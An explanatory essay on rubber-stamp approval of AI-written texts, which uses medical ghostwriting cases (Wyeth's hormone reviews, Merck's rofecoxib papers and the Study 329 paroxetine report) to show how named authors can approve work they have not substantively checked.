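# Nominal human oversight of AI-written publications, and what medical ghostwriting teaches about it

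## What an author's name promises, and how approval can be empty

Nominal human oversight, commonly called rubber-stamping, is approval by a person who is formally responsible for a piece of work but has not properly examined it. In publishing, it can occur whenever one party writes a text and another signs it. For example, a press officer may draft an article for a minister, a hired writer may draft a drug review for a professor, or an AI system may draft a company's safety report for a director. Often this does no harm, and few readers of the minister's article suppose that the minister wrote it. Readers of a medical paper or a news story expect more of the named author, and some will act on what they read.

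Ghostwriting in medicine is unusually well documented. For decades, drug companies had in-house or hired writers produce articles that appeared under the names of academics who had done little of the work. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from lawsuits and investigative journalism. Medical editors responded with rules on who may count as an author. People now sign AI-written text, meaning text whose wording, and often content, comes mainly from an AI system, and this again raises the question of what such a signature is worth.

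### Ghostwriters, guest authors and ghost management

Ghostwriting is writing a text, or much of it, without appearing among the authors or in the acknowledgements. If a freelance writer drafts a review of asthma inhalers for a manufacturer, and the published article names only two lung specialists, the freelancer is a ghostwriter. *Authorship*, a paper from a network of journal editors, reserves "ghostwriter" for unnamed writers who did not contribute enough to qualify as authors, and uses "ghost author" for unnamed people who did.

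Many ghost authors do none of the writing. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) took 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994–1995 and compared each trial's protocol, the plan written in advance, with the published article. They counted a ghost author whenever someone who had written the protocol, run the statistics or written the manuscript was not named anywhere in the publication. They found ghost authors in 33 trials (75%), and in 31 of these the missing people were statisticians. Two earlier surveys that asked authors had found rates of 13% and 11%. Those surveys covered other kinds of article, so concealment need not explain the whole gap, but people have reasons to hide ghost authorship, so asking them is plainly a poor way to count it.

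Conversely, a guest author is someone named as an author who did not contribute enough to deserve it. For example, a company finishes a trial report and invites a famous kidney specialist to be first author, and she contributes only one added reference and a thank-you note. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Perish or Publish Dilemma* reserves "guest" for a well-known name that raises a paper's standing or hides its industry ties, and calls authorship "gift" when the motive is gratitude and "coercive" when a senior person demands a place. The broad sense is more useful here because all three mislead the reader in the same way. Undeserved authorship is common however it is defined. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pooled low-quality surveys and found rates from 18% to 51%, depending on how the surveys asked.

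Ghost management is a company's hidden control of a publication from planning to placement, whoever writes the text. For example, a firm might design a trial, analyse the data in-house, decide which result to stress and pick the journal, then let an academic write every sentence from the tables it supplies. The firm would have shaped the article through these decisions without using a ghostwriter. Sismondo (2007) introduced the term in *Ghost Management* to cover such cases, arguing that study design, statistical analysis or the choice of journal may matter as much as the writing.

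Sismondo's main evidence is a document that surfaced in a lawsuit. It listed 85 manuscripts on the antidepressant sertraline that a communications agency was coordinating for the manufacturer, Pfizer. The agency tracked submission dates, journals' requests for changes and expected publication dates, and for some manuscripts it listed the author as "TBD" (to be determined). Sismondo searched Medline for 1998 to 2000 and found 479 articles with sertraline as a keyword and 211 with it in the title. He estimated that between 18% (85/479) and 40% (85/211) of the literature on the drug was managed in this way. These figures are probably a little high, because most but not all of the 85 manuscripts appeared in those years, and they describe one drug in its key marketing period.

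### When help with writing is legitimate

Researchers can still legitimately use a medical writer, a professional whom authors or sponsors pay to draft or edit medical papers. Many scientists write badly or slowly, and a medical writer may do the job better. The *Joint Position Statement for Professional Medical Writers*, from the professional associations AMWA, EMWA and ISMPP, sets out the conditions. The authors must have access to the relevant material, including protocols, statistical analyses and study reports. They must give intellectual input before the writing starts and throughout drafting. The final text must reflect their views and have their approval, and the paper must name the writer, the writer's employer and whoever paid. The asthma review would have met these conditions if the two specialists had studied the trials themselves, told the freelancer what they wanted to argue,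 corrected her drafts and thanked her and the manufacturer in print. EMWA's *Ghostwriting Positioning Statement* discourages calling such a writer a ghostwriter, because the word implies secrecy.

The editors of PLoS Medicine agreed in *Ghostwriting* (2009) that medical writers have a legitimate place, but they wanted no tolerance for involvement beyond technical support such as copyediting. The associations speak for people who earn their living from this work, which is a reason to read their statement with some care. Still, their conditions seem closer to the main issue than the editors' limit on the writer's tasks, because a professor who directs a writer closely knows what is in the paper, while one who writes alone from tables that a company selected may not. The practical weakness of the associations' approach is that readers can learn from an acknowledgement who helped and who paid,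 but cannot tell from the printed page whether the authors really directed the work.

### Credit and accountability

A byline names the people who wrote a work. It gives them credit, which in academic life means jobs, grants and promotion, and it identifies them as the people who must answer for the work. In 1994 Rennie and Flanagin wrote in the medical journal JAMA that the coin of academic credit "has two sides, and the reverse is responsibility". Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) quote this line in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* and call credit and responsibility inseparable. They examined authorship guidelines from 145 American research universities and found that only 61 (42%) explicitly linked credit with accountability.

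If a byline credits the wrong person, the first to suffer is usually a colleague. Failures of accountability affect more people, because most readers cannot check the work. A family doctor who reads a trial report has no access to the patients' records and no time to rerun the analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes accepting things on another person's word as a problem of vulnerability, because the hearer depends on the reliability and sincerity of someone who may be a stranger. A real author's name eases the problem somewhat by identifying a person who was in a position to know whether the report is right, whom others can question, and who stands to lose something if it is wrong.

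Guest authors and ghost authors both damage this arrangement. Kiermer and colleagues argue that a named author who did not contribute cannot be accountable for the research and so deserves no credit for it, and that hiding a contributor makes it impossible to hold that person to account for errors or undisclosed interests. AI systems fall outside the arrangement. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), rules out chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for accuracy, integrity and originality, and it makes humans responsible for whatever they submit. An investigator who uncovers a human ghostwriter can ask her what she did and who paid her, but when AI wrote the text, the investigator can question only the people who signed it.

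Readers of a scientific paper want it to have been checked before they rely on it. A signature arguably has some value even if the signer never read the text, because a person who expects to be blamed for errors has a motive to look for them. The signer then resembles a loan guarantor, who gives the bank security without knowing how the borrower will spend the money. But a guarantor can repay the bank's loss, which an embarrassed professor cannot do for a patient who took the wrong drug. The threat of embarrassment also has force only where somebody finds the error and traces it to the signer.

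### The four ICMJE criteria

Many journals, in medicine and outside it, refer authors to the ICMJE's definition of authorship. In plain words, an author is a person who has done all of the following:

1. made a substantial contribution to the research, by conceiving or designing it, or by obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. drafted the text, or reviewed it critically for its important intellectual content;
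3. given final approval to the version for publication;
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part of it.

A paper should list as authors everyone who meets all four criteria and no one else. Other contributors belong in the acknowledgements, including those who only raised the money, supervised the department or helped with the writing. A team may not keep a colleague off the list by denying them the chance to review and approve the draft.

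The 2004 version of the ICMJE criteria, which Gøtzsche and colleagues quote, had three conditions, with no separate one for accountability. It also required "revising" the article critically, where the present text has "reviewing". Because reviewing may leave a draft unchanged, a researcher who did a substantial part of the study can now qualify as an author without having written or altered a word. That is reasonable, since a careful reader may find nothing to change. But when someone else has drafted the paper, the honesty of the byline depends on how well the named authors read it. ICMJE leaves it to the authors themselves to determine who qualifies, and editors do not arbitrate.

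Kiermer and colleagues note that a geneticist on a large team may be unable to judge a statistician's work, and that it is often unrealistic to hold every author accountable for everything. They recommend that each author answer for their own part and that at least one person answer for the whole. Medical journals often call that person the guarantor.

### What makes a review substantive

A review is substantive if a competent person examines the content and has the evidence, the time and the power to change or reject it. Approval is nominal if any of these conditions is missing.

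Competence means being able to recognise the kinds of mistake the text might contain. A hospital manager who approves a statistical analysis she cannot follow is vouching for the analyst. Evidence means access to what the text is based on, which for a trial report is the data and the analysis plan, and for an AI-written news story is the documents and interviews. ICMJE (2026) added in its January revision that all authors should be able to review the data supporting the results, and that when academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data.

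Reviewers also need time, which organisations easily neglect. An editor who must approve sixty AI-written stories in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each, even without a break, and cannot telephone a source in that time. The law firm DLA Piper, writing about European rules on automated decisions, warns of workflows in which a person is "in the loop" on paper but has too little time and information. Lastly, reviewers need power, meaning that their objections can change the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work. An academic who may comment on a manuscript after the sponsor has settled its conclusions has a pseudo-option.

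Sterz and colleagues, who write about supervising AI systems in general, reach a similar list by asking what a person needs in order to avert a risk. The person needs causal power, sufficient knowledge of the situation (which includes both competence and evidence), self-control (which includes being able to stay attentive) and fitting intentions. The four conditions for reviewing a text include no counterpart to fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise lists willingness alongside authority and expertise. An employer can give a reviewer training, documents, a free afternoon and a veto, but the reviewer may still sign without reading, and then the approval is also nominal.

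### Approving in good faith

Approval can be empty even without bad intentions. Suppose a cardiologist has recruited forty patients for a company's trial of a blood-pressure drug. The company sends her a well-written manuscript and gives her two weeks to review it. She reads every line, corrects a dosage, and objects to a sentence in the discussion, which the company removes. She then approves the paper, sincerely believing that she has reviewed it. But the company's analysts have left three deaths out of the count, under a rule in an analysis plan that she never received, and the manuscript contains no trace of them. She has the competence, the time and the power to refuse, but she lacks the evidence to check the death count, the part of the paper that most needs checking.

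Sismondo points out that honorary authors may not see enough of how their articles were produced to know that a company managed them. *Don't blame me* (2026) sets out the usual view that people are responsible for a bad outcome only if they helped cause it and sufficiently understood the decision. The cardiologist had no way of knowing about the deaths, so it would be harsh to blame her for their omission, yet under the fourth ICMJE criterion she has agreed to answer for it. It is fair to blame her for signing without asking for the plan and the data.

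The same sincerity occurs outside medicine. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers who use software to score job applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of them thought their managers were making the decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were. In one case study, a manager has access to every applicant's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. She studies the applicants whom the software marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, which the regulator counts as rubber-stamping. Although the example concerns decisions about people rather than texts, an editor who reads the opening of an AI-written article closely and skims the rest is doing much the same thing. He would probably say, sincerely, that he had reviewed the article.

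## Wyeth's hormone therapy articles: how a ghostwritten review was made

American court records show, draft by draft, how academics gave this kind of approval. The drug company Wyeth sold Premarin, an oestrogen treatment for menopausal symptoms, and Prempro, which combines oestrogen with another hormone, a progestin. From the mid-1990s it paid DesignWrite, a medical communications firm in Princeton, New Jersey, to produce articles on these drugs, which academics then signed. Most were reviews, in which an expert weighs the published research on a treatment and advises other doctors. Few doctors go home and read trial reports, as Adriane Fugh-Berman of Georgetown University remarked in the Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A with Dr. Adriane Fugh-Berman* (2009), so they depend on experts to summarise the evidence.

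### How the documents became public

More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued Wyeth over breast cancers that developed while they were taking Prempro. Each side in an American lawsuit must give the other its relevant internal records, but the public often cannot see them. The New York Times article *Medical Papers by Ghostwriters Pushed Therapy* (Singer, 2009) reports that James Szaller, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, spent four years going through the records on ghostwriting. PLoS Medicine and the New York Times, which were not parties to the case, then asked the court to make the evidence public, arguing that hidden authorship could distort medical knowledge. A federal judge in Arkansas agreed on 24 July 2009, and about 1,500 documents became public a week later (PLOS, *Wyeth Ghostwriting Archive*).

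Universities had noticed very little ghostwriting. When Senator Charles Grassley's staff asked ten leading medical schools about it, seven replied that they had received no allegations since 2004. *Ghostwriting in Medical Literature* (2010), a report by the Senate Finance Committee's minority staff, includes one school's explanation that ghostwriting, unlike plagiarism, leaves no wronged author to complain. *Senator Moves to Stop Scientific Ghostwriting* (Singer, 2009) reported that eight months after Grassley released documents about an article signed by a New York University professor, the university had not looked into the matter because nobody had filed a complaint.

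Lawsuits also uncovered the records behind trial reports on the drugs rofecoxib and paroxetine. But litigation is a slow and selective way to discover ghostwriting. In the Wyeth case, the evidence emerged four to eleven years after the articles were published. Litigation also depends on patients who believe a drug injured them and on lawyers who look for damaging material. It uncovers more of what people wrote down than of what they said on the telephone, which matters for judging some of the authors.

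*The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) was the first academic analysis of the documents. Fugh-Berman had seen them during the litigation as a paid expert witness for the plaintiffs. She disclosed this and stated that nobody had paid her to research or write the article.

### The publication plan

In publication planning, a company decides which articles and conference posters about its drug should appear, where, when and with what message. In its programme for 1997, DesignWrite proposed to show the benefits of hormone therapy in heart disease, osteoporosis, Alzheimer's disease and colon cancer, among other conditions. In another proposal that year, the firm conceded that hormone therapy "continues to be a drug in search of a disease". Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings to discuss strategy and draft outlines. In 2002, Wyeth's management wanted more positive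 publications and asked for at least one study a month.

Review articles suited this purpose because they need no new data. A planning document advised staff to identify gaps in the data and "fill the gap with review papers". Review articles also had a legal advantage, because a company may not promote a drug for uses the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved, but the agency does not regulate journal articles as promotion.

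Fugh-Berman (2009), in *Ghostwriting 101*, reproduced the timetable that DesignWrite offered Wyeth in 1996 for a typical manuscript:

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the data report | Wyeth | open |
| Prepare the outline | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |
| Review the outline | Wyeth | 2 weeks |
| Write the first draft | DesignWrite | 4–8 weeks |
| Review the first draft | Wyeth | 2 weeks |
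| Write the second draft, using Wyeth's comments | DesignWrite | 2–3 weeks |
| Review the second draft | Named author | 2 weeks |
| Write the third draft, using the author's comments | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |
| Help submit to the journal | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |
| Answer the peer reviewers and resubmit | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |

On this timetable the academic first saw the article twelve to seventeen weeks after work on it began, by which time Wyeth had reviewed it twice. A DesignWrite vice-president described the same order to Wyeth in a 1999 email: the firm would choose a journal, analyse the data, write the manuscript, and then "recruit a suitable well-recognized expert to lend his/her name as author". Wyeth would release the manuscript for submission. Sometimes the recruiting fell behind. The PLoS Medicine editorial *Ghostwriting* quotes a 2003 email in which a DesignWrite employee thanked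 reviewers for approving a set of manuscripts, but said one manuscript could not move forward because she had no word on its authors.

In practice, some academics became involved earlier. Wyeth told Grassley's staff that two articles on breast cancer had authors who had commented on the outline, and that a third article's author had apparently joined at the first draft.

Estimates of the number of articles vary because people counted different things. Singer reported that ghostwriters had played a major part in 26 papers, which appeared in 18 journals between 1998 and 2005. Two weeks later she gave an estimate of 60 articles that Wyeth had hired DesignWrite to prepare. Wyeth counted 44 reviews by outside experts with "publication support" from DesignWrite, and DesignWrite claimed more than 50 peer-reviewed publications between 1997 and 2003. Some of these may not have been ghostwritten, as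 the PLoS Medicine editors conceded about the papers in the archive.

DesignWrite charged $20,000 for a review in 1996 and $25,000 later. It also received $25,000 for each of four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro. Wyeth told the Senate staff that it had not allocated payments to individual articles, which is hard to reconcile with these prices. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics were paid for signing, though they did gain credit for a publication. Because the money went to the writing firm, an academic could truthfully fill in a form about personal payments without revealing that Wyeth had paid for the article.

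### One article from outline to print

In 2003 a DesignWrite employee wrote a 14-page outline for a review of treatments for hot flashes and night sweats, with the author listed as "TBD". In July the firm sent it to Gloria Bachmann, a professor of obstetrics and gynaecology in New Jersey with about thirty years' experience in menopause research and practice. This was her best opportunity to exercise judgement, because an outline settles which treatments a review compares and what evidence it uses. She could have asked how the writer had chosen the studies, or whether a company that sold one of the treatments should be commissioning the comparison. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *Doctors Behaving Badly* (2009), she replied that the outline was "excellent as written", proposed a different title and named the journal where she hoped to publish.

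She received the first draft in September. "I only had one correction, which I highlighted in red," she wrote. She added that she did not think the article needed more drafts and that it deserved an A plus. *The Journal of Reproductive Medicine* published DesignWrite's draft nearly word for word in March 2005.

Bachmann told Singer that she had contributed her expertise, that her emails would not reflect telephone calls and meetings, and that the article was "what I believe". This may well be true, and the ICMJE criteria do not require an author to alter a draft she agrees with. But the outline existed before the firm had settled on an author, she approved it unchanged, and the published text hardly departs from the first draft. Any substantial unrecorded contribution must therefore have come in the weeks when the writer was turning the approved outline into that draft.

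She could have looked up every study the review cited, unlike a doctor who signs a trial report without seeing the data. She knew the field, and nothing in the published emails suggests that DesignWrite would have refused her changes. She had most of what she needed for a substantive review, but apart from the one correction, the emails contain no sign that she tested the argument.

The article called hormones the "gold standard" for hot flashes and described other therapies less favourably. That judgement was defensible, since doctors still regard hormones as the most effective treatment. But readers had no way of knowing that a hormone manufacturer had paid $25,000 for the comparison. The acknowledgements thanked several writers for "editorial assistance" without mentioning that they worked for DesignWrite, and a printed statement said the author had no connection to any company whose products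 the article mentioned.

### Authors who changed more

DesignWrite approached Sandra Leiblum about an article on sexuality after menopause. She was puzzled by the arrangement and asked whether she would be more of an editor than a writer. Karen Mittleman, who supervised DesignWrite's writers, answered that the firm would act as her "postdocs" and that she would have complete editorial control. Leiblum complained of many factual errors and of too much emphasis on hormones and too little on relationships, and she did not agree to be an author until the firm had made her numerous changes. But a 2004 article that she signed with Bachmann, apparently the product of this exchange, still connected the loss of oestrogen with lower self-esteem and reduced desire. Fugh-Berman lists it among the articles that carried Wyeth's messages about quality of life.

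Kwang Kon Koh, a professor who signed a review on hormones and the lining of the blood vessels, also had some influence. Klausner's *DIDA*, an announcement from the University of California archive that holds the documents, singles out the records of this article. In August 2000 DesignWrite contracted a freelance writer, Stephen Gutkin, to write it, and paid him for the outline in September, before Koh had confirmed he would be the author. In October a DesignWrite editor told Gutkin to cut anything that did not support the main message, which was that starting oestrogen early keeps the vessel lining healthy. The editor added that, "no matter what", Koh's "own additions will probably have to stay".

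Koh could therefore add to the article, but DesignWrite had its own writer remove material that did not help the message. In April 2001 Koh suggested naming Mittleman as a co-author, which would at least have shown readers that someone outside the university had helped write it. The article came out in 2003 with an acknowledgement of Mittleman's "editorial assistance" and no mention of Gutkin.

### Breast cancer and heart disease in the articles

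The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large study funded by the US government, is the best test of the articles' claims. In the part that concerns Prempro, researchers randomly assigned women to take oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, mainly to find out whether hormones prevented heart disease. They also monitored breast cancer as a safety issue. The National Institutes of Health stopped this part in 2002, three years early, because too many women taking the hormones were developing invasive breast cancer. The hormones also increased strokes and did not prevent cardiovascular disease, although they reduced fractures.

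The size of the cancer risk came up in the case of Donna Scroggin, one of the plaintiffs, which the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2009. *In re Prempro Products Liability Litigation* gives the clinical trial's first estimate as a relative risk of 1.24 over 5.6 years, meaning that women assigned to hormones were 24% more likely to develop breast cancer. That figure includes the 42% of the hormone group who dropped out. A later analysis of only the women who kept to their treatment put the relative risk at 3.56, which Scroggin's expert considered the best estimate. It is less reliable than the first because women who keep taking a drug may differ in other ways from those who stop.

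Before these results appeared, Wyeth had commissioned articles that minimised the risk. At a meeting with DesignWrite in June 2000, participants suggested John Eden, who directed a menopause centre in Sydney, as author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. In a letter to Wyeth's chairman, Grassley (2008) cited testimony that all the Wyeth employees at the meeting came from marketing, which the witness called unusual. The writer's instructions included explaining "why progestins may not be responsible" for breast cancer in hormone users, so the conclusion came before the review of the evidence.

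The article appeared in May 2003, ten months after the WHI results. It still described the epidemiological findings as inconsistent and the case against progestin as lacking a physiological basis. A careful doctor might have reached its conclusion honestly in 2000, when the studies conflicted. The *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* made the article an "Editors' Choice", according to KFF Health News' *Elsevier To Investigate Medical Journal Articles Allegedly Ghostwritten by Wyeth*. Other authors, including one of Wyeth's own doctors, then cited it.

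The Eighth Circuit called the writing company the article's true author and described the practice as "lawful, though questionable". But the journal's publisher later investigated and told Eden that it did not believe the article was ghostwritten. The disagreement may be partly about how much someone must edit a draft to count as its author. The published paper thanked two people for editorial help but did not name their employer or mention Wyeth.

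Wyeth reached more doctors through a journal supplement on breast health in October 2001. The supplement came from a meeting for which Wyeth and DesignWrite had invited the speakers and assigned the topics. One of the planned messages was that the evidence linking hormones to breast cancer was weak, and an article in the supplement stated that any increased risk "must be small". Wyeth paid about $413,000 for the meeting, the supplement and its accreditation as continuing education for doctors. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians. It acknowledged an educational grant from Wyeth and carried a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own, but it did not mention DesignWrite.

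In 1998 a randomised trial called HERS found no benefit from hormone therapy in women who already had heart disease. A ghostwritten article published in 2000 and signed by Lori Mosca still cited "remarkable consistency among epidemiologic studies" in support of a protective effect. Many such studies had found less heart disease among hormone users, but those women had chosen to take hormones and may have been healthier to begin with. An author who checked the sentence against its references could have approved it as accurate. She would have seen the problem only by asking how much weight such studies deserve beside a randomised trial. The WHI later found no protection in healthy women either.

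After 2002, DesignWrite shifted its plans to skin, sexual health and quality of life, and proposed stressing that the newly discovered risks applied to all hormone products. A 2004 article signed by Michelle Warren, a professor at Columbia University, argued that no hormone therapy was safer than another. It thanked four people for their help without disclosing that two worked for DesignWrite and two for Wyeth. Warren told Singer that she had worked on the article in meetings and telephone calls, and that leaving out the writers' affiliations and payment had been a mistake. She said she would never have taken on such a review without help, because it was too much unpaid work.

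### Did the academics have final control?

Wyeth's spokesman maintained that the articles were scientifically sound and that outside experts had reviewed them for the journals. DesignWrite's president said that the firm would take part in publishing only work whose scientific validity it fully trusted. Pfizer, which bought Wyeth in 2009, pointed out in a statement quoted in iMediaEthics' *Ghostwriters for Drug Company behind Dozens of Journal Articles?* that Fugh-Berman was a paid witness for the plaintiffs. It argued that even she had not shown that the articles were inaccurate or that the authors had given up control.

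Her role is a reason for caution about her broader conclusions. She considers it almost certain, for example, that marketing messages in journals contributed to the widespread use of hormones by women who had no medical need for them. That is plausible, but the effect cannot be measured from internal emails. Her account of how the articles were produced is better supported, because it rests largely on the companies' own words, which anyone can read in the public archive.

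The drafts support part of the defence. Leiblum withheld her name until she was satisfied, and Koh's additions stayed in. Singer also concluded that some authors had played significant roles, while others had made minor changes. But the companies set limits. When an author wanted to shorten a paper on bone loss and rewrite it for practising doctors, participants at a 2002 planning meeting agreed, provided that the paper kept the message that hormones were the most cost-effective prevention. Another author submitted a manuscript to a journal without waiting for DesignWrite, which sent him an updated draft so that he could add its revisions.

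One of Wyeth's tracking reports listed ten manuscripts that were complete before the named authors reviewed them, and any changes needed the company's final approval, according to KFF Health News' *Sen. Grassley Sends Letters to Wyeth, Medical Communications Firm Seeking Information*. The academics could refuse to sign, and some could insist on corrections, but they did not have final control.

Even a refusal might not have stopped an article. In 1999 Gerald Burr, a Wyeth employee, explained that commissioned papers could be reused by giving new authors Mittleman's version from before the first author modified it. "Wyeth owns Karen's draft, not the final publication," he wrote. Fugh-Berman believes that if an academic changed the message, the company would find someone else to sign the original. Burr's email does not record such a case, but it shows that Wyeth thought it could offer the unmodified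 draft to other authors.

Peer review was a weaker safeguard than Wyeth suggested, because writers at DesignWrite, which Wyeth was paying, also drafted replies to the reviewers. One reviewer objected to a claim that mattered to Wyeth's sales, that oestrogen had not been definitively shown to cause breast cancer. In its reply, DesignWrite called the requested change unjustified and the article's interpretation well documented.

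## Rofecoxib and paroxetine: academics who signed trial reports

A trial report is harder to check than the reviews that Wyeth's authors signed, because it rests on a protocol, patients' records and a statistical analysis, and in a company's trial the company usually holds all three. Gøtzsche and colleagues found that none of the protocols for the 44 Danish trials they studied gave the doctors running the trial a part in analysing the data. No protocol or publication stated that those doctors wrote the report, though some may have done so.

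The court records on the painkiller rofecoxib and the antidepressant paroxetine show how academics came to sign reports of this kind.

### Merck's rofecoxib papers

Merck withdrew rofecoxib (Vioxx), an arthritis drug, in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Patients sued, and their lawyers obtained the company's internal documents. Ross, Hill and colleagues examined these documents, most of them from 1996 to 2004, in *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (JAMA, 2008). They found about 250 relevant to authorship and also searched Medline for published articles on the drug.

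For trial reports, Merck employees prepared the manuscript, alone or with a medical publishing company, and Merck then recruited academics as authors, often listing them first or second. One draft, on a trial related to Alzheimer's disease, had "External author?" in place of the first author's name. For review articles, Merck's marketing staff planned the article and hired a firm to write it. Merck then recruited an academic, who was offered a fee and was commonly the only named author.

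Ross and colleagues checked 96 published articles for disclosures. Of the 24 trial reports, 22 (92%) disclosed Merck's financial support. Of the 72 reviews, only 36 (50%) disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. However, readers cannot learn from a funding disclosure who analysed the data or wrote the first draft.

Merck denied any wrongdoing, according to Our Bodies Ourselves' *More Controversy Surrounding Merck and Vioxx*. In the New York Times article *Merck Wrote Drug Studies for Doctors* (Saul, 2008), the company acknowledged that it sometimes hired outside writers to draft reports before doctors took them over, but disputed that those doctors did little of the research or analysis. The documents cannot fully resolve this dispute, because they are better evidence of who recruited the doctors than of what the doctors did afterward. Some of the JAMA article's authors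 had been paid consultants for the plaintiffs.

A writer in The Rheumatologist searched the same document database and confirmed some of the ghostwriting and misleading author orders. But for one single-author review, the only document that named the author was a grant request citing one of the author's articles. Someone else had sent the request to a different company, and it had nothing to do with rofecoxib. The general pattern therefore seems real, though the evidence against particular authors may be weak.

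### Who wrote the report of Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, funded Study 329 to find out whether paroxetine (Paxil or Seroxat) helped depressed adolescents. Starting in 1994, psychiatrists at 12 North American centres randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to receive paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The report appeared in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. It had 22 authors, led by Martin Keller of Brown University, and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for major depression in this age group.

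McHenry and Jureidini (2008), in *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting*, used litigation documents to trace how the paper was written. SmithKline Beecham hired a communications firm, Scientific Therapeutics Information. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, which draws on their work, the firm's writer wrote every draft, starting from a summary of the company's final study report, and revised with limited input from the named authors. In the published paper, the authors thanked her for "editorial assistance". Gizmodo's *Judge kills lawsuit against infamous study that might have increased teen suicides* reports that she and Keller contradicted each other about the first draft in sworn depositions.

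McHenry and Jureidini accept that the named authors took part in revisions, but conclude that the company kept control of the message. McHenry worked for the law firm Baum Hedlund as a research consultant, and Jureidini as an expert on the trial's data. Nine of the original authors reject the ghostwriting charge altogether. They wrote in a 2015 letter, which Healy (2015) reproduced in *Study 329*, that academics had initiated the trial and were the report's main authors, with industry collaborating.

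The paper thanked the writer by name, so she was not strictly a ghostwriter, but "editorial assistance" is a poor description of drafting a whole paper. Healy, a psychiatrist who helped reanalyse the trial, considers such acknowledgements a fig leaf. He objects more to authors who never had access to the data and can only assert that a paper's claims are true.

It is unclear how much of the data the 22 authors saw. Commenting on Healy's article, McHenry wrote that Keller had testified that he did not verify the data because he disliked reviewing pages of numbers. Another commenter, Bernard Carroll, recalled that companies then claimed ownership of trial data, and that an investigator might at best see the results from his own site. These are critics' remarks on a blog, and Carroll only suspected that this had happened in Study 329. Still, the drafting process alone left the paper several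 steps removed from the patients. Doctors filled in forms, the company condensed them into a study report, someone summarised that report, and the writer worked from the summary.

### An outcome switch in Study 329

In 2013 an international group of researchers asked drug companies to correct trials they had misreported, and proposed that independent teams do it if the companies would not. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329, maintaining that the 2001 paper "accurately reflects the honestly-held views" of its authors. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues therefore reanalysed the trial for the BMJ, following the original protocol, in *Restoring Study 329* (2015).

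In the protocol, the researchers named two main tests of whether paroxetine worked. Both used the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates depression from 0 to 52. The first was the average fall in score, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 4 points, the smallest they thought worthwhile. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6. The second test was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or ended at 8 or below. On paroxetine 60 of 90 patients responded (66.7%), and on placebo 48 of 87 (55.2%). Neither result was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced differences this large.

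Suppose someone drops one part of the second definition and counts a patient as a success only if the score ended at 8 or below. Patients whose scores halved but stayed above 8 no longer count, which removes three successes from the paroxetine group and eight from the placebo group. That leaves 57 of 90 (63.3%) on paroxetine and 40 of 87 (46.0%) on placebo, a statistically significant difference. The 2001 paper reported this measure as one of four on which paroxetine beat placebo.

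The switch did not require anyone to alter patients' scores. An academic who received the manuscript could divide 57 by 90 and confirm the reported percentage. She might also agree, correctly, that a score of 8 or below is a sensible sign of recovery. She would need the protocol to discover the switch, because it does not list the new measure on its own. She would also need the results on the planned measures to judge how serious the switch was, along with dated records of when the researchers chose the new measure and what they had seen by then.

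Testing many measures also makes a chance finding more likely. The paper listed eight, and Le Noury and colleagues found that the only four with significant results were the four missing from the protocol. The company had tested 28 in its internal study report. If researchers compare a useless drug with placebo on 28 independent measures, using the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. For eight measures it is about 34%. These figures are only a rough guide because measures of depression overlap, and luck may not explain all four results. But readers of the paper could not correct for the other 20 measures because it did not list them.

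### Harms that the paper made hard to see

The reanalysis found larger discrepancies on safety. The 2001 paper reported 265 adverse events on paroxetine. The company's study report gave 338, but Le Noury and colleagues counted 481 from that same report. They then read the original forms for 93 of the 275 patients and found 23 more events on paroxetine that nobody had copied into the company's listings. Such omissions were about as common in the placebo group, so they probably did little to favour the drug.

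The labels obscured more of the harm. The company used its own coding dictionary, which classed most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", a phrase that few doctors would read as a warning about suicide. The paper also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", and reported 115 such events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, less than twice as many. Without the headaches and dizziness, which were common in both groups, 61 events remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, about four times as many.

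The count of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour grew with each step back towards the records:

| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The last row includes the period when patients were coming off the drugs, and one imipramine case and one placebo case were classed only as possible. Small numbers like these depend on judgements about individual patients. Even so, five cases against one is easy to attribute to chance, but eleven against two is much harder.

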